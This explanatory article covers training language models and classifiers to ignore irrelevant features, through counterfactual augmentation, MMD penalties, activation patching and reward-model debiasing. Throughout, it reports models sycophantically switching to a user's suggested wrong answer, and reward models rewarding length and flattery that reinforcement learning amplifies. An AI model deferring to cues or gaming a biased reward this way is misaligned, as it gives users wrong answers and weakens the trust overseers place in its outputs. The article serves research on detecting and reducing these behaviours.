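# Training AI models to ignore features that should not influence their behavior

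## What it means for a feature to have no influence

A large language model's answer to a question often depends on irrelevant parts of the prompt, such as a person's name, the user's own guess at the answer, or a sign that the conversation is a test. Researchers have tried to train this dependence away. Some add training examples in which only the irrelevant part differs. Others penalize the statistical link between that part and the output, or train the model toward the same output, or even the same internal state, with or without the irrelevant part. Nearly every method faces two difficulties. A model that has stopped reacting to one phrase may still react to a different phrase, or to the same phrase in a different place. And a model whose outputs look unaffected in a test may still depend on the feature in cases the test left out, which is a reason to examine the model's internal state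 as well.

Suppose a user asks a model which planet has the shortest day, (A) Jupiter, (B) Mercury, (C) Mars or (D) Earth, and it correctly answers A. The user then asks the same question afresh but adds "I think it's B", and the model answers B, even though the user's opinion has no bearing on which answer is right. *Check My Work?* (2025), which tested chatbots in a simulated classroom, reports that one model answered B, C or D to a single question depending on how the student asked it. *Lie to Me* (2026) measured how often six kinds of hint moved twelve reasoning models (models that write out their working before they answer) to the hinted option. The average was 20.2% for the least susceptible model and 44.6% for the most susceptible.

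The added sentence is a *cue*. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) uses the word for text that points to one answer without giving valid evidence for it. More broadly, a cue is any feature of the input that should not affect the behavior in question. The question without the cue is the *clean prompt*, and the question with it is the *cued prompt*, which some papers call the "wrapped" or "biased" prompt.

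### The definition

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave the requirement a precise form. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to a feature Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′ that the feature can take, apart from exceptions whose total probability is zero. X is the input, here the whole text of the prompt. Z is the feature, here what the user suggests, and z and z′ are two of its values, say "suggests B" and "suggests nothing". X(z) is the text that would have existed if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed as it was. The model is f, so f(X(z)) is the model's output on that text. The equation requires the same output either way.

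"Everything else" means whatever Z does not cause, so the consequences of Z can change along with it. If Z is a reviewer's enthusiasm, and enthusiastic people write longer reviews, then the counterfactual review differs in length as well as in its adjectives. Changing only the adjectives, such as "great" to "bad", therefore produces an approximation of X(z′). A user's guess is easier to handle because a researcher can create both texts by including or omitting the sentence that states it. For most features of ordinary documents, only one of the two texts exists, and learning invariance without pairs requires assumptions about what caused what in the data.

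Language models usually draw each token at random from probabilities they compute, so the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs. For such a model, it makes more sense to treat f(X) as the probabilities of the possible answers than as a single answer. Invariance then means that the cue doesn't change those probabilities, even though two runs may still give different answers.

### Deciding what is irrelevant

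The equation does not determine which feature Z should be. Veitch and colleagues leave each analyst to judge which dependences are "spurious" for a particular use, and that judgment must specify a behavior as well as a feature. For example, a user's age may influence a model's answer about a drug dose but should not influence its answer about the date of a battle. A user's guess should not change which planet the model says has the shortest day, but the model may mention the guess while rejecting it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) designed the training method in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* around this difference. The method equalizes how often the model gives the suggested answer, without directly constraining what else the response contains.

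It is not obvious that a model should ignore a user's guess, because some users know the subject and their guesses are evidence. Gupta and colleagues therefore count it as a drawback when training makes a model less responsive to correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. A similar question arises for attitudes to risk, which Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues measured in current models in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026). They want a model's choice between a gamble and a sure payment to stay the same when the offer is reworded. They are less sure that it should stay the same across contexts, since different attitudes to risk may suit different decisions.

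Treating too much as irrelevant can also leave a model with little information it can use. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, proved that when all the variables are discrete, the only invariant functions in almost all causal models are those that use nothing Z influences. If Z influences everything in the input, only constant functions remain, which give everyone the same output. This is a problem for attributes such as sex or race, because many writers on fairness have argued that these attributes influence nearly every recorded fact about a person to some degree.

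### Correlation, information and cause

Counterfactual invariance is the causal claim that changing the feature would not change the output. People easily confuse it with two different claims, that the output is uncorrelated with the feature and that the model contains no information about the feature.

A feature can influence a program's decisions without being correlated with them. Suppose a screening program admits half of the applicants named Anna and half of those named Omar, so that names and decisions are uncorrelated. Among applicants with even file numbers, it admits every Anna and rejects every Omar, and among those with odd file numbers it does the reverse. Every applicant would then have received the opposite decision under the other name. This example is adapted from a two-coin example by Fawkes and Evans, who also prove a more general result. Invariance implies certain statistical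 independences, but no set of independences bounds how often the output would have stayed the same under a different value of the feature.

A model's predictions can also correlate with a feature that has no influence on them. Veitch and colleagues describe a dataset that keeps only films with at least 100 reviews. If only excellent horror films attract that many, horror will correlate with high ratings in the data. A model that uses only the reviewers' opinions will then predict higher ratings for horror on average, even though changing a film's genre would not change the model's prediction.

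The claim about information concerns the network's internal *activations*, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token as the model processes a prompt. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers share a running total called the *residual stream*. Each layer takes this total as input and adds its output back to it, so the total after layer 20 is the token's initial encoding plus everything the first 20 layers have added.

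To find out whether activations carry information about a feature, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the feature from the activations alone. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that later layers use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks internally, stresses this limitation. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested whether a model uses a property, such as a word's part of speech, by deleting it from the activations and measuring how the model's word predictions changed. How easily a probe could recover a property did not reliably indicate how much it mattered for the predictions. In the planet example, a model that can quote "I think it's B" back to the user must contain that sentence in some form. There is no reason to train this ability away, because invariance requires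 only that the sentence have no effect on the answer.

The standard test of whether a model uses a feature is the *interchange intervention*, or activation patching. A researcher records some of the model's activations on one input, the *source*, then runs the model on another input, the *base*, replacing the corresponding activations with the recorded ones and letting the computation continue. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) denotes this by IntInv(M, base, source, V), the output of model M on the base input when the internal variables V hold the values that the source input would have given them. If the output moves toward what the source would have produced, the replaced activations carry a cause of the difference between the two outputs. An unchanged output is weaker evidence that the model does not use the feature, because networks often hold the same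 information in several places, and it may have reached the output through activations that were not replaced.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied activation patching to suggested answers in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Activations from a clean prompt were copied into the same prompt with a wrong suggested answer added. Without any intervention, the model avoided the suggested answer 49% of the time. Copying in clean activations at every layer and every position of the prompt raised the figure to 86%. Copying them in at layer 20 alone raised it to 65%, so the cue's effect evidently does not pass only through that layer's activations. Some of the remaining 14% were factual errors. Others may have come from the cue, since the patching stopped once the model began its response and the text of the suggestion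 was again available to it.

### Where training can act

Training changes a network's *weights*, the stored numbers that determine how it turns an input into activations and an output. It does so by lowering a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network is from doing what the trainer wants. *Fine-tuning* continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, typically prompts with a target response for each. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates its own responses, a rule or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

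The simplest approach is to change the training data. A trainer can add the planet question with "I think it's B" attached and A as the target answer, along with many similar examples, and leave the training procedure unchanged. This requires knowing the right answers. A trainer can instead use a loss on outputs that rewards the model for giving the same answer to the cued prompt as to the clean one, whether or not its clean answer is correct. This needs no labels, but it doesn't correct answers that the model gets wrong even without the cue.

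The loss can also apply to activations. Training then shrinks the distance between the residual streams on the cued and clean prompts, in the hope that similar internal states will lead to similar answers. Finally, a trainer can use interchange interventions, which swap in activations from another prompt, and penalize the network when the resulting output differs from the prediction of a causal diagram drawn up beforehand. With the planet question, swapping the activations in the part of the network meant to hold the user's opinion should leave the answer at A.

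### Counting switches

Testing whether the training has worked requires counting how often the cue changes the model's answer. Suppose we choose one wrong option as the cued option for each of 100 questions, then run every question with and without the cue. Imran and colleagues count a switch *toward* the cue if the model gives the cued option only when the cue is present, and a switch *away* from it if the model gives that option only when the cue is absent. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that a model may also answer B on the bare question, receive the suggestion C and choose another option, which counts as neither.

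Suppose that on each question the model picks the cued option 5% of the time without the cue and 40% of the time with it (the rates Imran and colleagues use as an illustration). Out of 100 answers, an average of 38 will switch to the cued option when the cue is added (0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38), and 3 will switch away from it. But about 5 answers will also switch to the cued option between two runs without the cue (0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475). Subtracting these 5 from the 38 leaves about 33 answers in 100 as the effect of the cue.

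Let p be the probability that the model picks the cued option without the cue, and q the probability with it. The rate of switches toward the cue is (1 − p)q and the chance rate is (1 − p)p, so the difference is (1 − p)(q − p). Unless p is 1, this difference is zero exactly when the cue leaves the probability unchanged, which makes it the right quantity to measure. The raw count of switches lacks this property, because a model that guesses evenly among four options and is unaffected by the cue will still switch toward it on about 19 of every 100 questions.

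Comparing totals, such as 40 cued answers against 5, avoids that problem but creates another. If a cue moves half of the answers toward an option and half away from it, the totals match even though every answer has changed. Totals also hide chance variation. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examined a benchmark in which one language model judges the responses of others. Rerunning the benchmark unchanged moved the overall score by about a point but changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes.

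*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) measures how much a user's objection influences a model's answers. Huang and Zhang replay a conversation in which the user disputes the model's answer, replay it again with only the objection deleted, and subtract the second rate of changed answers from the first. On moral questions, a fairly confident contrary opinion raised GPT-5-mini's rate of changed verdicts by 38.1 percentage points and did not change Claude Opus 5's rate.

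A second clean run does not control for wording. Adding or changing a feature also changes the wording of the prompt, and models can react to that alone. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the first result does not show sensitivity to gender. They propose comparing each edit with a baseline of paraphrases that change about as many tokens.

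Paraphrasing can be a much stricter baseline than rerunning the same prompt. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their output, and found that between 0.7% and 2.7% of items changed outcome across identical runs. Rewording the prompts without changing their meaning produced roughly 11 to 58 times as much variation. A baseline from one model is also a poor guide to another's. Mikaelson and colleagues estimated the guaranteed number of game tokens that a model values as much as a 50% chance of 20. Reversing the order of the two options shifted the estimate by 0.95 tokens for Claude Opus 5 but did not change it for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 or Gemini 3.8 Flash.

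## Text classifiers that react to irrelevant words

Researchers developed the first of these training methods for text classifiers, which assign labels such as "positive" or "negative" to text. Most of the experiments in this section date from 2019 to 2021 and used networks far smaller than today's chatbots, so their accuracy figures reflect the models of that time. Classifiers already had the same problem of relying on irrelevant features, however. For example, simple classifiers trained on IMDb film reviews treated "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one, although neither word expresses an opinion of the film.

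### Editing the training examples

In *counterfactual data augmentation*, a person or a program changes one feature of a training example, gives the result the correct label, and adds it to the training data. If the edit changes the irrelevant feature, the label stays the same. For example, a favorable review of a horror film becomes an equally favorable review of a romance. The label flips when the edit changes the relevant feature instead, making the review unfavorable but keeping the film a horror film.

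In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to rewrite about 2,500 IMDb reviews so that each review's label flipped between positive and negative. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8.

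Such edits break the link between genre and label because they reverse the label without changing the genre. Suppose "horror" appears in 80 negative reviews and 20 positive ones. The edited copies add 80 positive reviews and 20 negative ones that contain the word. With 100 of each, the word no longer predicts the label. The workers don't need to know that "horror" was causing a problem.

Kaushik and colleagues trained a Bi-LSTM, a kind of network common before transformers, on 1,707 original reviews. It classified 79.3% of the original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of their edited versions, little better than guessing. After training on the edited reviews as well, it classified about 82% of the originals and 92% of the edited versions correctly. Training on 3,400 original reviews gave only 80.4% and 59.6%, so the larger amount of data does not explain the improvement. BERT, a transformer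 that Google had already trained on a large body of text, improved less, from 82.2% on the edited reviews without any in its training data to 95.1% with them.

The edited test reviews favor models trained on edited reviews, because the same pool of workers wrote both sets under the same instructions. A BERT model trained to tell edited reviews from originals succeeded 77.3% of the time, so the edits had a recognizable style. Reviews from other sites are better evidence. On Amazon product reviews, BERT scored 85.1% after training on a mixture of original and edited reviews, and 80.0% after training on the same number of original reviews. The gains on Yelp and Twitter were slightly smaller.

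Each rewrite took a worker about five minutes. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) had a program do the editing instead. The program trains an ordinary classifier and lists the words that most affect its output. It then searches for pairs of sentences with opposite labels that are nearly identical apart from one such word in each, such as "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book". A close match suggests that the word itself determines the label. The program replaces the words it identifies this way with antonyms throughout the training data and flips the labels.

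Among reviews of Kindle books, for example, "free" appeared mostly in negative ones, and the original classifier gave it a weight of −1.41. Adding the edited reviews moved the weight to −0.92. Removing the link completely would have required an edited copy of every review containing "free", but the program could edit only reviews that also contained a word it had identified as decisive.

On full-length IMDb reviews, the automatic edits raised accuracy on the human-edited test set from 61.5% to 74.4%. Accuracy reached 85.7% when people chose the 282 decisive words, close to the 86.9% achieved with human rewrites. But the automatic edits lowered accuracy on ordinary test reviews from 81.6% to 74.2%. Wang and Culotta attribute the loss to the new classifier relying less on shortcuts that still work on ordinary reviews. This probably doesn't fully explain the loss, because human rewrites also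 weakened the shortcuts, yet accuracy on ordinary reviews was 81.8%. Clumsy automatic edits may also have contributed.

A program can also edit the wrong words. In *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Plyler and Chi (2025) give the example of a beer review that praises both smell and taste but is labeled only for smell. If the program reverses the sentence about taste and flips the label, the new example strengthens the false link between taste and the smell label. They propose editing in several rounds, with the model trained in each round choosing the words to edit in the next. For a simplified model with two features and enough data, they prove that errors shrink from round to round if the initial error rate is below a threshold and grow if it is above. Poor edits remain a problem with recent language models. *Macro* (2026) compares several sources of machine-written edits on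 two multilingual datasets. One source lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2%, and only one source improved accuracy on both datasets.

### When the edits are too much alike

Augmentation did less well on natural language inference, where a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Kaushik and colleagues had also collected edits for SNLI, a dataset of such pairs. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared two versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. One was trained on 1,700 original pairs and 6,600 edited ones, the other on 8,300 unedited pairs. The augmented version did no better on MNLI, a dataset that draws on more varied texts.

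The model trained with the edits did outperform a version trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but the edits helped no more than the same number of new examples. Earlier research had found that writing a new pair takes about as long as editing one, so Huang and colleagues saw no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data. Kaushik and colleagues had reported a gain from 44.6% to 64.6% with the same data, but they measured it on edited premises much like those used in training.

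Part of the reason is that a minimal edit repeats most of the original, so the augmented data contained only 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary data. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, identified a more serious problem. Suppose the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something." An editor makes the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" occurs in both versions, which have opposite labels, so in the training data it looks as irrelevant as "horror" did in the film reviews. Yet changing "two" to "three" would also have made the hypothesis false. Augmentation weakens the label's link with everything the editors left unchanged, including relevant evidence.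 Joshi and He prove for a linear model that if the edits cover too little of the relevant evidence, augmentation produces larger errors than leaving the data unaugmented.

They found the same effect in practice. After training on 700 original pairs and 700 edits that only inserted words, RoBERTa scored 79.3% on new edits of that kind. It scored 55.0% on edits that added or removed a negation, compared with 69.3% when trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. Accuracy on MNLI rose when they included more kinds of edit without increasing the number of examples.

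Repetitive editing can also strengthen an existing shortcut. In SNLI, a hypothesis containing a word such as "not" is usually a contradiction, and even more often in the edited pairs. On MNLI pairs that contained such a word but were not contradictions, training on the edits gave 55.7% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for ordinary data. Huang and colleagues saw a similar decline when they tested their models on hypotheses ending in the irrelevant words "and false is not true". The augmented model did worse than even the one trained on the 1,700 originals.

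One remedy is to make the edits more varied. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) searched millions of sentences for passages that expressed the opposite opinion, then gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, words from those passages to use in its edits. On SST2, another collection of film reviews, these edits raised accuracy from 84.6% to 90.8%, while human edits raised it to 88.2%. On human-edited test reviews, human edits led to slightly higher accuracy, 88.5% against 86.4%.

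### Text that causes the label and text that the label causes

Augmentation requires someone to work out how a text would read if the unwanted feature were different, which is hard for a feature such as tone. Veitch and colleagues developed a method that needs only a record of that feature for each training example, not edited examples. They showed that the right form of the method depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

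Suppose a classifier reads product reviews and predicts which ones shoppers will vote helpful. Shoppers read a review before they vote, so the text causes the label, Y. The unwanted feature, Z, is the reviewer's sentiment, and changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should not change the prediction. If a classifier instead predicts star ratings from film reviews, the data is *anti-causal*, meaning that the label causes the text, because the reviewer forms an opinion and then writes to express it. The unwanted feature here could be the film's genre.

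In both cases, Veitch and colleagues divide the text X into three parts according to their causal links with Y and Z. In the case of helpfulness votes, these are:

- X_Z^⊥, the part that sentiment does not influence, such as information about sizes.
- X_Y^⊥, the part that does not influence the votes but that sentiment may influence, such as the choice between "great" and "nice".
- X_{Y∧Z}, the part that sentiment influences and that influences the votes. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful.

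These parts of the text matter because a counterfactually invariant classifier can depend only on X_Z^⊥. If X_Z^⊥ is statistically independent of Z, the classifier's output must be too. Nobody has to identify the parts in an actual review.

Whether it is independent depends on how Y and Z came to be associated. One possibility is *confounding*, in which something else influences both. For example, books may attract more positive reviews than other products and also more readers who vote. Another is *selection*, in which the dataset includes only certain combinations of Y and Z, as when it keeps only films with at least 100 reviews. Veitch and colleagues' theorem covers three situations. If f is counterfactually invariant to Z, then:

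- in anti-causal data, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y;
- if the text causes the label and there is no selection, though there may be confounding, f(X) ⊥ Z;
- if the text causes the label, there is selection but no confounding, and the association is "purely spurious", f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", so f(X) ⊥ Z means the classifier's outputs have the same distribution for every value of Z. Adding "| Y" means this holds among examples with the same true label, though not necessarily overall. An association is *purely spurious* if someone who already knew X_Z^⊥ and Z would learn nothing more about Y from the rest of the text.

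When star ratings differ by genre, as in the dataset of frequently reviewed films, even a classifier that ignores genre can predict higher ratings for one genre on average. Its predictions would suggest that genre affects its output only if they differed between genres for reviews with the same true rating.

When the label is helpfulness votes and there is no selection, sentiment is independent of the part of the text it doesn't influence. An invariant classifier's output should therefore be independent of sentiment across the whole dataset. Comparing only reviews with the same label would create a misleading association. A review that readers voted helpful despite containing little information probably had some other advantage, such as being about a book, and book reviews tend to be positive. Among helpful reviews, information and sentiment are thus associated even though they are independent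 overall.

### Penalizing the dependence

Veitch and colleagues train a classifier toward the appropriate independence by adding a penalty to its loss. The penalty uses the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which measures how different two probability distributions are. Given one set of outputs a and another set b, its square is

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here k measures the similarity of two outputs, and is highest when they are equal and falls as they move apart. The formula compares the similarity of outputs within each set with the similarity between the two sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, these similarities are equal on average and the MMD is zero. With the bell-shaped k that Veitch and colleagues used, different distributions always have an MMD above zero.

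When Y and Z each have two values, the two penalties are

marginal penalty = MMD(P(f(X) | Z=0), P(f(X) | Z=1))

conditional penalty = MMD(P(f(X) | Z=0, Y=0), P(f(X) | Z=1, Y=0)) + MMD(P(f(X) | Z=0, Y=1), P(f(X) | Z=1, Y=1))

The marginal penalty compares all outputs for one value of Z with all outputs for the other. It suits data in which the text causes the label and confounding links Y to Z. The conditional penalty compares outputs separately for each true label, and it suits anti-causal data and data in which selection links Y to Z. With either penalty, the training loss is the usual classification loss plus λ times the penalty, so a larger λ puts more weight on independence. Later researchers applied such penalties to reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training.

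### Testing the penalties

In their first experiment, Veitch and colleagues used an artificial feature so that they could construct exact counterfactuals. They randomly assigned each Amazon clothing review one of two meaningless suffixes and attached it to a few very common words, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy". They then selected reviews so that one suffix went with high ratings 70% of the time and the other with low ratings equally often, which made the suffix a useful shortcut. After training BERT to predict the rating, they swapped the suffixes in the test reviews and counted how often its prediction changed.

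Ratings cause the text of reviews, so the conditional penalty is the one that fits the causal structure. With this penalty, the swap changed 1.4% of predicted labels, and accuracy on ordinary test reviews fell only a little. The lowest figure with the marginal penalty was 2.8%. A strong marginal penalty could also make the predicted probabilities stable, but it severely reduced accuracy.

The second experiment used real sentiment, with a review's star rating as a proxy. In one task, BERT predicted whether readers would find a review helpful, so the text caused the label. In the other, it predicted whether the product had the category tag "Clothing". The product determines what the reviewer writes, so this data was anti-causal. To test sensitivity to sentiment, Veitch and colleagues replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. The matching penalty made the predictions less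 sensitive to these replacements in both tasks. In the clothing task, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive than with no penalty.

The makeup of the training data may explain this. Veitch and colleagues had selected the reviews so that the tag applied to 70% of those with one sentiment and 30% of those with the other. A classifier that used only words about the product would therefore correctly predict the tag more often for one sentiment than for the other. The marginal penalty discourages this difference. The classifier can reduce the difference by detecting the sentiment and adjusting its prediction in the opposite direction, but this makes it depend on the feature it should ignore.

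Veitch and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant classifier with the lowest loss on the training data also has the lowest loss of any invariant classifier on new data, provided that only the non-causal link between Y and Z has changed. In experiments on Amazon reviews, they varied the strength and direction of this link in the test data. Classifiers trained without a penalty became much less accurate as the link moved away from its training value, and in the helpfulness task their accuracy fell below chance. Classifiers trained with the matching penalty lost less accuracy, but they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data, where the link still helped prediction.

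The last experiment concerned the same link between negation and contradiction that human edits had strengthened. MNLI is anti-causal because its writers were given a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it. Veitch and colleagues grouped the pairs by label and by whether the hypothesis contained a negation word, then measured accuracy in the worst group. The conditional penalty raised worst-group accuracy substantially and lowered overall accuracy only slightly, while the marginal penalty did not improve worst-group accuracy. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the classifier gave every pair the same answer, which satisfies the independence condition but reduces worst-group accuracy to zero.

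### What independence does not guarantee

A classifier can satisfy the right independence condition without being invariant, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out, as they did for the applicants named Anna and Omar. More dependence can remain hidden when the outputs are more evenly divided. Fawkes and Evans derive a formula for the possible range when outputs have two values. If a classifier calls half of all reviews positive whatever the value of Z, anywhere from none to all of its answers might change with Z. If it calls 90% of them positive, at most 20% of its answers might change.

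Veitch and colleagues mention other ways a classifier can appear independent of Z when it isn't. Some values of Z may be missing from the training data, or an unrecorded common cause may hide the effect of Z. Penalties calculated from unpaired data cannot rule out these possibilities, so the experiments also needed examples with swapped suffixes and adjectives.

Perfect invariance can reduce accuracy even where the shortcut fails, because the part of the text that depends on both Y and Z can contain evidence that is valid everywhere. Suppose reviewers quote a film's jokes only when it is a comedy and they liked it. A quoted joke then shows that the rating is high, in any dataset. But the same reviewer would not have quoted a joke if the film had been a drama, so a classifier that is invariant to genre must ignore the joke. If the reviews contained no other evidence, it would have to make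 the same prediction for every film. Veitch and colleagues prove that this disadvantage disappears when the association is purely spurious. If every value of Z also occurs with more than one label, the best invariant classifier then has the best worst-case performance across the shifts they consider.

The penalties can also remove more information than invariance requires. For example, experienced reviewers might be both more critical and better at describing how a shoe fits. Sentiment would then be associated with descriptions of fit without influencing them, so a marginal penalty would discourage the classifier from using those descriptions.

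### When augmentation provably works

Augmentation can avoid the choice between penalties. In *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, Wang and Veitch (2022) consider data in which Z is associated with the label but does not cause it, and edits that change only Z and its consequences, so the label stays the same. If the edits cover every value Z could take, a trainer can obtain the most accurate invariant predictor by requiring the model to represent each example and its edited versions identically. If the association is purely spurious, adding the edited examples to the training data also works. Both results hold whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

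Real edits rarely meet these conditions. Wang and Veitch note that changing the colors in a photograph of a bird can make it show a different species, so the original label no longer fits. Networks also sometimes memorize the particular changes in their training data and fail on other changes.

Edits can be incomplete even when each one looks correct. In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) imagine that 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic. Sarcastic reviewers write in a positive tone about products they dislike and in a neutral tone about products they like. An editor who sees a positive review will assume the writer liked the product and will write a negative version. But a sarcastic writer would have disliked the product, and would have written a neutral review if they had liked it. Without that neutral version in the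 training data, nothing prevents the classifier from treating neutral reviews differently. Mouli and colleagues recommend telling editors to consider each likely explanation of the original text, not just the most likely one.

Better information about how the text was produced can improve the edits. In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) studied restaurant reviews in which mentions of food were correlated with the overall rating. An ordinary classifier scored 64% on a test set built to expose its reliance on this correlation. Adding examples that a language model wrote without guidance lowered the score to 62%. Having the language model rewrite each review to resemble a similar one that differed in whether it mentioned food raised the score to 75%. They also trained classifiers to identify medical conditions from clinical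 notes, where a caregiver's writing style can act as a shortcut because certain patients tend to see certain staff. On notes from other hospitals, augmentation based on patients with similar medications and test results outperformed an MMD penalty.

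## Reward models that favor length and flattery

Developers cannot write a formula for a good chatbot reply, so they usually train a second network to recognize good replies. This network, a *reward model*, takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a number, the reward. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that get high rewards. A reward model can pick up irrelevant features just as a text classifier does, but its errors also affect what the chatbot learns.

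### How a preference for length reaches the chatbot

Reward models learn from comparisons. People, or sometimes another language model, see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

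Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the replies, and r is the reward. If the two rewards are equal, the probability that y₁ is preferred is 50%. If the reward for y₁ is higher by 2, the probability is 88%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the chosen reply and y_l is the rejected one.

The loss doesn't depend on why people chose one reply over another. If they usually chose the longer one, length helps to predict their choices, whether they valued the extra content or only the appearance of effort. The same is true of flattery. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help, because they contain the same bias.

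Reinforcement learning can then greatly enlarge a small bias in the reward model. Training typically maximizes the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two replies are equally good and equally likely at first, but the longer one gets 0.2 more reward. The reward model would predict that people choose the longer one only 55% of the time. With β = 0.1, the ideal solution makes the chatbot about seven times as likely to give the longer reply as the shorter one.

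Recent reward models still have such biases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", among the features that reward models can favor. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on questions where each model gave the correct answer the highest reward. When the researchers added a user's wrong suggestion to the question, the models preferred the suggested answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

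### When length is a sign of quality

A complete explanation often takes more words than an incomplete one, so a reward model shouldn't ignore everything that goes with length. Fein and colleagues therefore define length bias with correctness held fixed. For each school math problem in a set, they generated a wrong solution, a correct one of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded version of the correct one (about 480 words). An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded.

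An older reward model did no better than chance at picking the correct solution when neither was padded, but it usually picked the correct one once that one was padded. Several newer models became less accurate when the correct solution was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity and had apparently overcorrected.

Fein and colleagues reduced both errors by finding the average difference between the activations for padded and unpadded solutions, then removing that component from the activations. The same approach could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without side effects, such as reducing agreement with correct ones.

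### Penalizing dependence on the unwanted feature

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply the MMD penalty from the previous section to rewards. Their loss is

loss = −average log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) + λ × Σ MMD(P_m(r), P_m′(r))

The first term is the ordinary comparison loss. For the second, Wang and colleagues sorted replies into bins by the unwanted feature. P_m(r) is the distribution of rewards in bin m, and the sum runs over pairs of bins. The penalty is therefore low when short, medium and long replies receive similar ranges of rewards. They tried 10, 20 and 30 bins for length. For demographic features, they used keywords to define four age groups, three gender groups and five racial groups, for 60 combinations.

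They tested both the marginal penalty, which they call *unconditional*, and the conditional penalty, with "chosen" and "rejected" as the labels. Their causal diagram, in which the reply causes the person's choice, supports the unconditional version.

To test the effect on length, the researchers trained 60 chatbots from Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, using reward models with the conditional MMD penalty. They compared these with 56 chatbots trained on an ordinary reward model, most of them with a direct deduction for length. The MMD penalty gave a better trade-off between the length of the replies and how often they beat the starting model's. The chatbots therefore improved, but the test concerned the same feature that the penalty targeted.

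The sycophancy test is much weaker evidence. Every prompt contained a question and the user's tentative answer, which was always correct. Wang and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen reply in 80% of training comparisons and to the rejected reply in the other 20%. They then sampled 50 replies to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

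These figures exaggerate the change in individual replies. If each reply independently had a 97% chance of containing the phrase, all 50 would contain it for only about 22% of prompts. The test also used the same phrase as the training data. Because the user was always right, the test could not show whether the chatbot would stop endorsing false claims.

The discrimination test went beyond the training keywords. The chatbot had to make decisions about people, such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant, and the test estimated how much age, race and gender affected its answers. Some prompts stated all three attributes, while others gave only an age and a name, such as Wei Li. Names were not among the keywords. On the prompts with names, the average effect was 0.224 with an ordinary reward model, 0.158 with the conditional penalty and 0.107 with the unconditional one.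 But the conditional penalty increased the effect of gender from 0.181 to 0.264. A judge model found little change in the general quality of the chatbot's replies.

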